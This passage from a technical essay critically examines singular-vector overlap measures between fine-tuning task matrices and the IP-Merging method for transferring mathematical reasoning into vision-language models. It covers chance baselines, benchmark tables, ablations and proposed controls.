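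$$\mathrm{MSO}=\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{\min(k_A,k_B)}.$$

The measure is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. A value of 1 therefore doesn't mean the subspaces are identical. If one model has 10 directions and the other has 1,000, the second subspace may contain all of the first and much more.

An energy share can also bring back the ordering problem. In the swapped matrices, the leading direction holds $25/41$ of the energy, or 61%. For any share up to 61%, Mode Subspace Overlap keeps one vector from each matrix and equals 0. Just above 61%, it keeps two and jumps to 1. Ponkshe and colleagues sensibly test many values of $\eta$, because a single value could fall on either side of such a jump.

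They also use a measure that takes account of strength, the energy-kept ratio:

$$E_k=\frac{\|P_A B\|_F^2}{\|B\|_F^2}.$$

It is the share of $B$'s energy that survives projection onto the leading $k$ directions of $A$. It isn't symmetric, since projecting $A$ onto the directions of $B$ can give a different answer. These are the results for the swapped matrices:

| Measure | Directions used | Result |
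|---|---|---|
| Corresponding-angle score $S_1$ | leading one from each | 0 |
| Subspace overlap | leading one from each | 0 |
| Subspace overlap | leading two from each | 1 |
| Mode Subspace Overlap, $\eta=0.5$ | leading one from each | 0 |
| Mode Subspace Overlap, $\eta=0.9$ | leading two from each | 1 |
| Energy of $B$ kept by $A$ | leading one from $A$ | 0.39 |
| Energy of $B$ kept by $A$ | leading two from $A$ | 1 |
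| Cosine of the whole task matrices | all | 0.98 |

### Singular values that are nearly equal

The swapped example may look contrived, but it only requires two singular values to be close. In that case a small change to the matrix can reorder the directions or blend them. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&4.9\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{with}\quad\begin{pmatrix}5&0.05\\0.05&4.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries are only 1% of the largest entry, yet they rotate the leading singular vector by

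$$\tfrac12\arctan\frac{2\times0.05}{5-4.9}=22.5^\circ,$$

so the cosine falls to 0.92. If the lower right entry were 1 instead of 4.9, the same disturbance would rotate the vector by 0.7 degrees. Roughly, the rotation grows with the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the singular values. Changing the 5 in the first matrix to 4.8 goes further and swaps the order of the two directions, which takes the score from 1 to 0.

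A disturbance of that kind might come from a different random seed, a few more training steps or rounding to bf16. A subspace changes little under it as long as the subspace contains both directions of the close pair or neither. The stability of a subspace of $k$ directions depends on the gap between singular values $k$ and $k+1$, so it is best to choose $k$ just before a noticeable drop in the values.

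Hu and colleagues plot the first 100 corresponding angles in one MLP layer, and the cosine for the leading pair is far higher than the rest. They infer that the leading direction is strongly linked to mathematical reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the largest singular value of a matrix is often much larger than the others, while later ones are close in value. Two models could therefore share most of directions 2 to 100 in a different order, and their corresponding-angle scores for those directions would still be close to 0. Measuring the subspace overlap of those 99 directions together would distinguish the two explanations. For unrelated models, the overlap should be about 0.024.

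The same doubt applies to the fine-tuned image classifier. Chen and colleagues found that only the leading singular vectors in its higher layers kept their direction, and they concluded that the weaker ones don't transfer. But some of the weaker vectors may only have changed position in the ordering.

### Agreement expected by chance

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an expected squared cosine of $1/d$ with any one of them. The expected absolute cosine is

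$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos\theta|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

which is 0.012 for $d=4{,}096$. Across a whole model, some scores will be higher by luck. The largest of 224 random scores would be about 0.05. Even the lowest selection threshold that Hu and colleagues tried, 0.1, is well above that.

The chance level varies between matrices. The input of a down matrix in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 entries instead of 4,096, which lowers the expected absolute cosine to 0.008.

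For subspaces, $Q_A^\top Q_B$ has $k_A\times k_B$ entries, each with an expected square of $1/d$. Dividing their sum by the smaller of $k_A$ and $k_B$ gives the baseline that Ponkshe and colleagues use:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}]=\frac{\max(k_A,k_B)}{d}.$$

With 10 vectors from each matrix and $d=4{,}096$, the chance level is 0.002, so an overlap of 0.25 is about a hundred times the chance level. With 1,024 vectors, the chance level is 0.25, so the same overlap is what unrelated models would produce.

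Measures based on energy need particular care because $k$ varies from layer to layer. Suppose one model has a LoRA change that needs 14 directions to reach 90% of its energy, and the other has a diffuse full fine-tune that needs 1,000. The chance level is then 0.24, although one of the subspaces is tiny. One simple correction is to subtract the chance level $c$ and rescale:

$$\frac{O-c}{1-c}.$$

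After correcting for chance, a layer with an overlap of 0.30 and a chance level of 0.25 scores 0.07, while a layer with an overlap of 0.10 and a chance level of 0.002 scores 0.10. Ranking by raw overlap would reverse their order.

Scoring above chance is easy because the baseline assumes that every direction in the space is equally likely, which is not true of any trained network. Under plain gradient descent, each update to a weight matrix is a sum of products of an output error signal and an input vector, so the right singular vectors of the total change lie in the space spanned by the matrix's inputs. This holds only roughly for most language models, because the AdamW optimiser rescales individual entries. If the matrix's inputs in both models were spread evenly over the same 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, right singular vectors from two otherwise unrelated weight changes would have an expected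 absolute cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.012, and ten-vector subspaces would overlap by 0.1 instead of 0.002.

Agreement well above chance shows that the two directions have some common cause. That might be a shared skill, but it could also be similar text, a shared answer format, an earlier stage of training or the structure of the pretrained weights. Ponkshe and colleagues found overlap above chance for every pair of updates they compared, including a pair in which one was trained on maths problems and the other on harmful answers. A more demanding baseline is the score between the receiver and a third model that has the same ancestor but was fine-tuned on something unrelated to maths. This score includes the effect of most of the ordinary causes of agreement, which random vectors leave out.

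### Input directions, output directions and strength

Two weight changes whose right singular vectors agree respond to the same input, but they may produce different outputs from it. For example, let $A=5\,u\,v^\top$ and $B=5\,w\,v^\top$, where $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular. The right vectors have an agreement score of 1, but the left vectors have a score of 0, and so does the cosine between the two matrices. If a shared skill means producing the same output from the same input, both the left and right vectors should agree.

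Hu and colleagues use right vectors only. Wu and Pan use left vectors, for a reason specific to merging. They want to know how much of a task matrix is lost when a merged model can write only to a limited set of output directions, whose projection is $P$. Since $\Delta W=U\Sigma V^\top$ and multiplying by $V^\top$ doesn't change the sum of squares,

$$\|(I-P)\,\Delta W\|_F^2=\|(I-P)\,U\Sigma\|_F^2.$$

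The right vectors drop out, so left vectors are the natural choice for predicting that loss, but this gives no reason to prefer them for locating a skill. Ponkshe and colleagues also compute with left vectors, although one sentence in their description calls them right singular vectors. Checking the formula or the code is safer than relying on the name.

The left and right singular vectors also represent different things in different matrices. The right vectors of the query, key, value, gate and up matrices are directions in the residual stream, while those of the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix are patterns over attention heads or hidden units. Using a single threshold for right vectors therefore treats two kinds of agreement the same way, even though the spaces they are measured in may differ in size.

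Most of these measures also ignore the sizes of the singular values. Wu and Pan drop the singular values from the loss above so that their distance reflects direction alone. The tenth direction therefore counts as much as the leading one, even if it holds a thousandth of the energy. The corresponding-angle score is also unaffected by how much fine-tuning changed a layer, or by whether the leading direction holds 90% of the energy or 2%.

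The cosine between whole task matrices includes everything that the other measures leave out. If $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the singular values of $A$ and $B$, its numerator is

$$\langle A,B\rangle_F=\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i\,\tau_j\,\langle u_i^A,u_j^B\rangle\,\langle v_i^A,v_j^B\rangle.$$

The cosine between the two matrices compares every direction of one with every direction of the other, on both sides, weighted by strength and with a meaningful sign. It also takes less compute because it requires no SVD. However, it can't show partial agreement. Positive and negative terms may cancel, and two changes that respond to the same inputs but write to perpendicular outputs have a cosine of 0. Reporting the cosine alongside the right and left overlaps would show which kind of agreement a layer has.

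Zhou and colleagues tested how well 28 measures, including the overlap between singular vectors, predict the accuracy that models retain after merging. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image-classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For the overlap of the top ten singular vectors, left or right, the correlations with retained accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero with 190 pairs. The cosine between whole task vectors did no better. Oddly, the overlap of the ten weakest right singular vectors did better for two of the methods, reaching 0.28. The best single predictor was the dot product of the models' average activations, which requires running the models and reached 0.57 for one method.

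This counts against using subspace overlap to predict in general whether two models will merge well. It is less relevant to choosing layers, because Zhou and colleagues averaged each overlap over all layers, which removes the differences between layers that localisation depends on. Their merged models also had to retain two different tasks, not gain a skill from a donor.

### Task matrices or whole weight matrices

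All these formulas accept any two matrices of compatible shape, and some papers apply them to whole weight matrices before and after training. Comparing $W_0$ with $W_{\text{ft}}$ shows how far one training run rotated the existing directions, whereas comparing two task matrices shows whether two runs changed the weights in similar directions. Two whole fine-tuned matrices both contain the same pretrained weights, which are much larger than the changes from fine-tuning, so their singular vectors can agree almost perfectly even if the changes have nothing in common.

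Whole-matrix comparisons often involve very small angles, which are hard to measure by cosine because the cosine stays close to 1 as a small angle grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cosine of an angle below about 0.01 degrees rounds to exactly 1. Björck and Golub recommend computing the sines instead, as the singular values of $(I-P_A)Q_B$.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares whole matrices before and after training and keeps all the singular vectors. For a square matrix of full rank, every principal angle is then 0 on both sides, however much training changed the weights. A rectangular matrix can show rotation only on its longer side, which is the output side for an MLP's up matrix.

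Jin and colleagues plot the principal angles for one up matrix and find that they rise smoothly towards 90 degrees. They describe this as small rotations of the leading singular vectors and large rotations of the weak ones. But principal angles are sorted from smallest to largest, so the tenth angle need not correspond to the tenth singular vector, and the curve would rise even if the leading vectors had rotated most. To find out which vectors moved, one could measure how much of each original singular vector remains in the leading subspace of the trained matrix.

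## Selecting layers by the score and merging them

Hu and colleagues built the corresponding-angle score into a merging method, IP-Merging (for "identify" and "project"), which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They use the score to choose which weight matrices of a vision-language model receive the maths model's changes. If the merged model does better at maths, they take this as confirmation that the chosen matrices matter for mathematical reasoning. Some of the improvements are large enough to take seriously, but it is much less clear that they depend on which matrices are chosen.

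### The merge, step by step

IP-Merging treats each weight matrix separately. Hu and colleagues call each matrix a "layer", so selecting a layer can mean taking the up matrix of layer 20 but not its down matrix. For each pair of task matrices, $\Delta W_M$ from the maths model and $\Delta W_V$ from the vision-language model, the method computes the leading corresponding-angle score, $S_1$. If $S_1$ reaches a threshold, the maths model's task matrix goes on to the next step. Otherwise, the vision-language model keeps its own weights for that matrix.

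A matrix that passes contributes all of its directions to the merge, and the unscored directions can make up most of the change. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three models they had trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The leading direction accounted for a median of 18% of a task matrix's squared size in a Qwen3 model, 13% in a Llama 3 model and 9% in a Mistral model.

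The next step rescales the maths model's change. In the models that Hu and colleagues plotted, maths training had moved the weights further than training on images had, and they worried that the larger change would swamp the smaller one. They therefore multiply it by the ratio of the two nuclear norms (the nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values):

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^V}{\sum_i\sigma_i^M}.$$

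If the vision-language model's singular values add up to 10 and the maths model's to 40, $\lambda$ is 0.25. If the sums are reversed, $\lambda$ is 4 and the method amplifies the maths model's change. Equal sums don't guarantee equally strong leading directions, since singular values of 9 and 1 have the same sum as 5 and 5. Hu and colleagues' argument about swamping concerns the largest singular value, so scaling by the ratio of sums is only a rough correction.

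They then project the rescaled change onto the right singular vectors of $\Delta W_V$, so that it responds mainly to inputs that the vision-language model's own fine-tuning responds to. Each direction gets a weight based on its score,

$$\gamma_i=\frac{\exp(S_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\exp(S_j)},$$

and the method adds the result to the vision-language model:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_0+\Delta W_V+\lambda\,\Delta W_M\sum_{i=1}^{d}\gamma_i^2\,v_i^V (v_i^V)^\top.$$

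This formula can't have produced the published results. The weights add up to 1, so they average $1/d$, and each one enters the product twice. With two directions and equal scores, both weights are 1/2 and the projection shrinks the change to a quarter. With 4,096 directions, it shrinks a typical component to about one seventeen-millionth. Even a leading direction with a score of 0.9 would keep less than a millionth of its strength. Saving the model in bf16 would round away changes that small, so the merged model would be identical to the starting model.

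The code, which doesn't seem to be public, presumably used some other normalisation. If the weights averaged about 1, the projection would leave most of the maths model's change almost as it was, but would multiply the part along the vision-language model's leading direction by $e^{2S_1}$, which is 2.7 for a score of 0.5 and 6.0 for a score of 0.9. Without weights, the projection would normally do nothing in a gate or up matrix, because the right singular vectors span all 4,096 input dimensions. It would remove part of the change only in a down matrix, where 4,096 vectors can't span 11,008 input dimensions.

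### Which matrices LLaVA's scores select

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the selected matrices hold less than 10% of the model's parameters. Most are MLP matrices in layers 17 to 31, and a few are in layers 3 and 4. Hu and colleagues also mention a small number of attention matrices early in the network. They don't give the number of MLP matrices selected, but each has about 45 million parameters, so the 10% limit allows at most about 15 of the model's 96.

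MLP matrices hold two thirds of the parameters in each layer but are only 43% of the matrices, so an MLP majority by parameter count would be unremarkable, while a large majority by number of matrices would be more informative. The concentration in layers 17 to 31 probably isn't an accident, since those layers are slightly less than half of the network. Hu and colleagues note that it fits other work on where reasoning happens, such as *Bring Reason to Vision* (2025), which places reasoning mainly in the middle and late layers.

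They also scored Table-LLaVA, the version with further training on tables, and found that a larger share of its matrices passed. They attribute this to Table-LLaVA having already learned some mathematical reasoning. The localisation account predicts this result, but the comparison covers only two models, and the extra training changed more than mathematical ability.

### Scores before and after merging

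Hu and colleagues tested the merged models on four benchmarks of math problems with images. MathVista covers charts, geometry, word problems and textbook questions. MathVerse presents each problem in several versions that move information from the text into the image. DynaMath generates variants of 501 problems, and MathVision has 3,040 problems from competitions. The remaining benchmarks in the table test general abilities, including reading text in photographs (TextVQA). Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after merging.

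| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 25.2 → 28.2 | 55.4 → 60.2 | 66.1 → 67.6 |
| MathVerse | 11.3 → 15.3 | 24.8 → 28.5 | 38.5 → 39.0 |
| DynaMath | 15.4 → 16.1 | 40.8 → 41.0 | 50.7 → 51.4 |
| MathVision | 11.1 → 11.8 | 16.3 → 19.1 | 24.9 → 25.2 |
| MMMU | 34.2 → 34.4 | 50.7 → 50.7 | 61.6 → 61.9 |
| TextVQA | 47.5 → 47.6 | 83.8 → 84.0 | 81.9 → 82.3 |
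| MMBench | 62.7 → 63.1 | 80.3 → 80.8 | 84.4 → 84.6 |

No score falls, which is impressive for a method that involves no training. But LLaVA's starting scores were low. MathVista reports that random guessing scores about 18% on its benchmark and always giving the most common answer scores about 26%. Random guessing on MathVerse scores about 12%. LLaVA started slightly below the most-common-answer baseline on MathVista and slightly below random guessing on MathVerse.

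A model can score below chance if it often fails to give a usable answer. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the original LLaVA produces meaningless text when asked about a table, while the merged model reads the numbers and explains the rate of change. Some of LLaVA's improvement may come from giving usable answers more often. Qwen2-VL is a better test of mathematical reasoning because it scored far above chance before merging.

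Hu and colleagues report no error bars, but Ji and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the sampling error. They compared two merged versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 1,000 MathVista questions. Exactly one version was right on 123 of them, so the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy is about ±2.2 points. With a weak model that guesses a lot, there would probably be more such questions. If they made up a quarter of the total, the margin would be ±3.1 points.

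By that standard, Qwen2-VL's gains on MathVista (4.8 points), MathVerse (about 4 points) and MathVision are probably more than luck in the choice of questions, as is LLaVA's gain of about 4 points on MathVerse. LLaVA's 3.0-point gain on MathVista is borderline. InternVL3's gains are all too small to distinguish from zero. So are all three DynaMath gains, since Ji and colleagues' margin on that benchmark was about 1.9 points.

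The merge seems to transfer something useful in these experiments, and the consistency of the results is better evidence of this than most of the individual gains. Hu and colleagues report 14 combinations of models on MathVista, and the merged model beat the original every time, by 0.5 to 4.8 points. LLaVA gained 0.5 points from MetaMath-7B, 1.4 from WizardMath-7B, 2.2 from ToRA-7B and 3.0 from ToRA-Code-7B. ToRA-7B wasn't built on Code Llama, so Code Llama's training on code can't be responsible for all of the benefit. A 13-billion-parameter LLaVA gained 1.8 points. VL-Rethinker-7B, a vision-language model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, went from 72.7 to 75.2.

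### Selected matrices compared with all of them

Hu and colleagues support the selection most directly with an experiment on MathVerse using LLaVA. The original model scored 11.3%. Adding the maths model's task vector everywhere, by ordinary task arithmetic, lowered the score to 9.8%. Adding it only in the selected matrices raised the score to 13.4%, and the full method with rescaling and projection reached 15.3%. They write that the gain from selection "verifies the critical role" of the selected parameters.

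The breakdown by type of question suggests a different explanation for the 9.8%. On the four versions of MathVerse that put at least some of the problem in text, task arithmetic averaged 12.0% and the original model 11.9%. On the version that puts the whole problem in the image, task arithmetic scored 0.9% and the original model 9.1%. Adding the maths changes throughout the model therefore barely affected LLaVA's results when it could read part of the problem as text, but removed most of its ability to solve problems given only as images. Changing less than a tenth of the model would naturally do less of this damage, regardless of which layers were chosen.

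The comparison may also be unfair to task arithmetic. Hu and colleagues tried nine scaling factors from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. On MathVerse, a factor of 0.1 gave 6.5%, and the best result came at 0.9. If the factor had scaled only the maths changes, 0.1 should have left LLaVA close to its original 11.3%. The factor probably also shrank LLaVA's own task vector, so that at 0.1 the model lost nine tenths of the weight changes it had learned from images. IP-Merging always keeps that task vector at full strength.

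Later work suggests that merging at every layer can be harmless or even helpful if the vision-language model's own weights stay intact and the addition is small. Ji and colleagues took the change that reinforcement learning on maths problems had made to a Qwen3 model and added 5% of it to every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen3-VL-8B. MathVista rose from 75.0% to 76.1% and MathVerse from 42.0% to 44.5%. Moving every matrix 5% of the way towards the maths model did slightly better, at 76.7% and 45.3%. Moving them 20% of the way lowered MathVista to 74.4%, and replacing them gave 61.0%.

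The range of safe merge strengths can be narrow. In *FRISM*, Huang and colleagues added a reasoning model's changes to every matrix of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 47.4% to 46.4% at a strength of 0.10, but to 26.9% at 0.15. A fair test of layer selection would therefore compare it with a whole-model merge at a small, carefully tuned strength. Hu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

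### Removing the selection and moving the threshold

Hu and colleagues did test what happens to LLaVA on MathVista without each part of the method. The original model scores 25.2%.

| Selection | Rescaling | Projection | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 25.8 |
| no | yes | no | 26.2 |
| no | no | yes | 25.6 |
| yes | no | yes | 26.3 |
| yes | yes | no | 26.3 |
| no | yes | yes | 26.7 |
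| yes | yes | yes | 28.2 |

Rescaling and projection reach 26.7% with no selection at all, which is half of the full method's gain. Adding selection to those two steps brings another 1.5 points, or 15 questions out of 1,000. Adding it to rescaling alone brings 0.1 points, and to projection alone 0.7. All three differences are within the sampling error. (The accompanying text credits the individual steps with gains of 3.3, 3.7 and 3.1 points, which would imply a starting score of 22.5% instead of 25.2%. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

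The 28.2% is also close to the best result in a sweep of thresholds. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Threshold | LLaVA, MathVista | LLaVA, MathVerse | Qwen2-VL, MathVista | Qwen2-VL, MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 25.2 | 11.3 | 55.4 | 24.8 |
| 0.1 | 25.4 | 14.5 | 59.3 | 27.8 |
| 0.2 | 26.2 | 14.8 | 59.7 | 28.0 |
| 0.3 | 26.4 | 15.3 | 59.8 | 27.9 |
| 0.4 | 28.4 | 14.7 | 59.7 | 28.0 |
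| 0.5 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 59.7 | 27.9 |
| 0.6 | 27.3 | 14.6 | 60.2 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 27.6 | 14.4 | 60.1 | 28.5 |
| 0.8 | 27.0 | 14.4 | 60.1 | 28.4 |

LLaVA's headline scores on the two benchmarks seem to come from different thresholds, about 0.4 for MathVista and 0.3 for MathVerse, and no single threshold in the sweep achieves both. Hu and colleagues appear to have picked the thresholds by looking at the test results, which biases the headline scores upwards. Averaged over these eight thresholds, LLaVA's gain on MathVista is 1.6 points instead of 3.0. Four of the eight score below the 26.7% that the method reached without selection. The bias matters much less for Qwen2-VL, whose average gain on MathVista is still 4.4 points.

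Apart from LLaVA's spike at 0.4, the threshold makes very little difference. The two leading directions are 84 degrees apart at a score of 0.1 and 37 degrees apart at 0.8. If agreement between the directions marks the matrices that carry mathematical reasoning, one might expect thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8 to give very different results.

The flat curve can be read as evidence for localisation. Every matrix that passes at 0.8 also passes at 0.1, so the same high-scoring matrices take part in every merge. If those few matrices produce the gain, lowering the threshold only adds others that make little difference. The score would then have found the important part of the network, with the important matrices scoring well above the cut-off.

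The other reading is that the choice of matrices hardly matters. Adding any moderate amount of the maths model's change might help, perhaps by making the model write out its working or finish its answers, with roughly the same effect whichever matrices it is added to. The 26.7% result without selection fits this reading better.

Hu and colleagues could have narrowed this down by reporting how many matrices pass at each threshold. If the matrices' scores cluster near 0 and near 1, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 select nearly the same matrices, and the sweep hardly tests the selection. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' merged three-billion-parameter model got identical results on all nine benchmarks at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, which almost certainly means that the same matrices passed both times.

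### Retests on newer models

Huang and colleagues applied IP-Merging to newer vision-language models, mostly with donors that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and generally reported the best. These are average accuracies in percent on six benchmarks of reasoning about images:

| Vision-language model | Donor | Original | IP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
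| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SmallThinker-3B | 33.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OpenThinker3-7B | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | QwQ-32B | 57.3 | 56.9 |

On average, the method did not improve reasoning. It also made perception somewhat worse in the Qwen2.5-VL models, where the average on three perception benchmarks fell from 79.7% to 77.0% for the 3B model and from 78.6% to 77.1% for the 32B model. Using it to merge LLaVA-Next-8B with another reasoning model, DeepThought-8B, raised the average on three reasoning benchmarks from 16.4% to 16.5%, whereas ordinary task arithmetic reached 17.9%.

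Low thresholds sometimes made performance collapse. The 3B model's average fell to 18.8% at a threshold of 0.2, and Huang and colleagues report another collapse with OpenThinker3 at 0.2 and 0.3. They blame the rescaling step. IP-Merging assumes that training on images changed the weights less than training on reasoning did, which keeps $\lambda$ below 1. If the vision-language model's change is much larger, $\lambda$ is well above 1 and the method adds the donor's change at several times its original strength. They don't report the values of $\lambda$. The explanation is plausible, though, because adding the DeepSeek donor's changes to every matrix of the 7B model had already failed at a strength of 0.15.

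The threshold may therefore also limit the damage from a badly sized addition, because raising it leaves fewer matrices to merge. For the 7B model with the DeepSeek donor, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased average reasoning accuracy from 46.2% to 47.7% and TextVQA from 81.6% to 82.9%. ThinkLite-VL's average reasoning accuracy rose by the same amount, from 48.0% to 49.5%. The original models averaged 47.4% and 49.7%, so both results are what we'd expect if a stricter threshold simply kept the merged model closer to the original.

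The retests may not be conclusive. Huang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which learns how strongly to add each singular direction. They probably had to write their own version of IP-Merging, and it can't have followed the printed formula, which would have changed nothing. They also never tried a threshold of 0.6, which worked best for Qwen2-VL in Hu and colleagues' sweep. But in that sweep Qwen2-VL gained more than 4 points on MathVista at every threshold Huang and colleagues used, so their choice of thresholds is unlikely to fully explain their results.

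The type of donor may matter more. Hu and colleagues' largest gain came from Qwen2-Math, a maths model, while InternVL3 gained very little from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation. Huang and colleagues also found a small gain when they combined the same donor with an InternVL3 model. But long-reasoning donors can still help. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation raised the MathVista score of a Llama 3 version of LLaVA by 2.3 points.

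Ji and colleagues retested IP-Merging and got more favourable results. They merged a donor, Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning on maths problems, into the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. IP-Merging raised scores on all five benchmarks, including MathVista from 75.0% to 77.4%, MathVerse from 42.0% to 46.6% and MathVision from 37.5% to 42.8%. It also beat moving every matrix 5% of the way towards the donor, but by only 7 questions out of 1,000 on MathVista and 7 out of 304 on their sample of MathVision. The scores come from single runs, and Ji and colleagues don't state the threshold.

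They also counted responses from which the evaluation software couldn't extract an answer. On MathVista there were 5 for the original model and 6 after IP-Merging, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain there. The responses became 28% longer on average, which fits the idea that the donor passes on a tendency to reason at greater length.

Several methods that don't select layers did better in the same comparison. STAR, which keeps the strongest singular directions of each task matrix and restores the matrix's original nuclear norm, reached 79.1% on MathVista. Ji and colleagues' own method, which keeps only the leading direction in each matrix, reached 81.0%. They also had an interest in showing that their method worked, but the results suggest that one can transfer mathematical reasoning without first finding the matrices where two models agree.

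### A matched control with random matrices

Hu and colleagues don't compare the selected matrices with random or low-scoring ones of the same number and size. Without that comparison, a gain after merging shows that adding the donor's change to the selected matrices can work, but not that it works better there than elsewhere.

Suppose the threshold selects 12 MLP matrices and 2 attention matrices. As a control, the researcher draws other random sets with the same number of each type, merges each set in the same way, and tests all the merged models on the same questions. Another set should contain the 12 MLP and 2 attention matrices with the lowest absolute scores. The threshold has to be fixed beforehand on separate questions, because otherwise the researcher can try several versions of the selected set but only one version of each random set.

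The researcher should scale the total addition to every set of matrices to the same Frobenius norm, as well as matching the number of parameters. IP-Merging scales each addition to the size of the vision-language model's own change in fine-tuning, so a set that changed more would otherwise receive a larger total addition. The projection complicates this slightly because its weights depend on the scores, so the control is worth running both with and without the projection.

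Some of the random sets should also match the selected matrices in depth. If most of the selected matrices are in layers 17 to 31, they may work well only because late layers tolerate changes better or influence the answer more. Random sets from the same layers would show whether using the score works better than picking late MLP matrices at random. If these sets do as well as the selected set and sets from the whole network do worse, then depth explains the gain and the singular vectors are unnecessary.

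If the score is irrelevant, the selected set has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random sets. The 19 extra merges are practical because none of them involves training. The number of questions is a larger burden, because 1,000 are too few to reliably detect a difference of 1.5 points, the gain from selection in Hu and colleagues' ablation. If 12% of answers switch between right and wrong, as in Ji and colleagues' comparison, narrowing the margin of error to 1 point takes about 4,600 questions.

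If merging the selected set clearly improved maths more, that would be good evidence that the score helps to choose where to merge, but it wouldn't show that the transfer needs those matrices. Merging all the other matrices instead, again with the same total addition, would test this. If maths improves just as much, the transfer doesn't need the selected matrices, however well they work by themselves.

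Ji and colleagues ran a similar control for directions. In every matrix, they replaced the leading direction of the donor's change with a random direction of the same strength. Over ten random draws, the MathVista score averaged 74.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The original model scored 75.0%, and the leading directions raised that to 81.0%. The weakest directions gave 73.1%. So the gain depends on the donor's leading directions and not just on the size of the change, at least for this pair of models.

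The choice of matrices mattered less in Ji and colleagues' experiments. Applying their own method to the 144 attention matrices alone gave 79.4% on MathVista, and applying it to the 108 MLP matrices alone gave 78.8%. On DynaMath, the MLP matrices did slightly better, at 68.9% compared with 68.5% for attention. Each group alone gave well over half of the full gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the useful change is mainly in a few MLP matrices. However, these groups are much larger than the sets that IP-Merging selects, and Ji and colleagues didn't compare early layers with late ones.

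## Agreement and disagreement caused by the training run

The singular vectors of a task matrix depend on what the model learned, but also on details of training such as the random seed, the training objective, the learning rate and the average input to each layer. These details can make the vectors of two models agree when the models share no skill, or differ when the models have learned the same thing. So a high score, which IP-Merging uses as a sign that two models learned something in common, can also result from these details.

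### Six training objectives on the same maths solutions

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, kept the data fixed and changed the training objective. They took a set of about 40,000 maths problems, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write four solutions per problem, and marked each solution right or wrong. Then they trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these solutions in six ways:

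- SFT imitates all the solutions.
- RFT (rejection fine-tuning) imitates only the correct ones.
- RIFT weights the solutions by whether they are correct.
- DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives that token.
- Offline GRPO compares each solution with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, but uses the fixed solutions instead of sampling new ones from the model.
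- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs, making the better solution more likely relative to the worse one.

Every run used rank-32 LoRA on the 144 attention matrices, left the MLPs unchanged, and started from the same random seed. For each matrix, Nikolich and colleagues computed the principal angles between the leading ten left singular vectors of two updates, and also compared the first left and first right singular vectors directly. The angles below are medians over the 144 matrices. The cosines are means, and are for comparisons with the group of SFT, RFT and RIFT, which are nearly identical to one another.

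| Compared with SFT | Smallest angle | Largest of ten angles | Cosine, first left vectors | Cosine, first right vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 6.7° | 36° | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| RIFT | 8.2° | 40° | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Offline GRPO | 18.5° | 76° | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DFT | 26.7° | 85° | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 54.6° | 90° | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |

Random ten-dimensional subspaces of this size would have a smallest angle of roughly 80 to 85 degrees, so even DPO shares something with SFT.

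The shared directions are unlikely to carry mathematical reasoning, even though all six runs trained on maths, because the updates that agree most closely belong to models that got worse at grade-school maths. The original model solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems. After SFT it solved 87.6%, and after offline GRPO 87.3%. RFT, RIFT and DFT ended up at about the same level. DPO, the outlier in the table, stayed at 94.2%.

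These models may agree partly because they share a style of answering. On the harder AIME 2026 competition problems, the median correct solution was about 1,100 characters long after SFT and 5,100 after DPO. All nine correct DPO solutions included a step that checked the work, and none of the three correct SFT solutions did. The sample is very small, but a habit of writing short answers without checking them would explain both the agreement and the lower accuracy.

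DPO looks different partly for reasons other than its objective. Nikolich and colleagues trained it with a learning rate ten times smaller, as is conventional, and on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 solutions. In a separate test, they changed only a run's learning rate by a factor of ten, and the cosine between the two whole updates was about 0.55, close to the 0.57 between the SFT and DFT updates.

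### Why a new seed changes the right singular vectors

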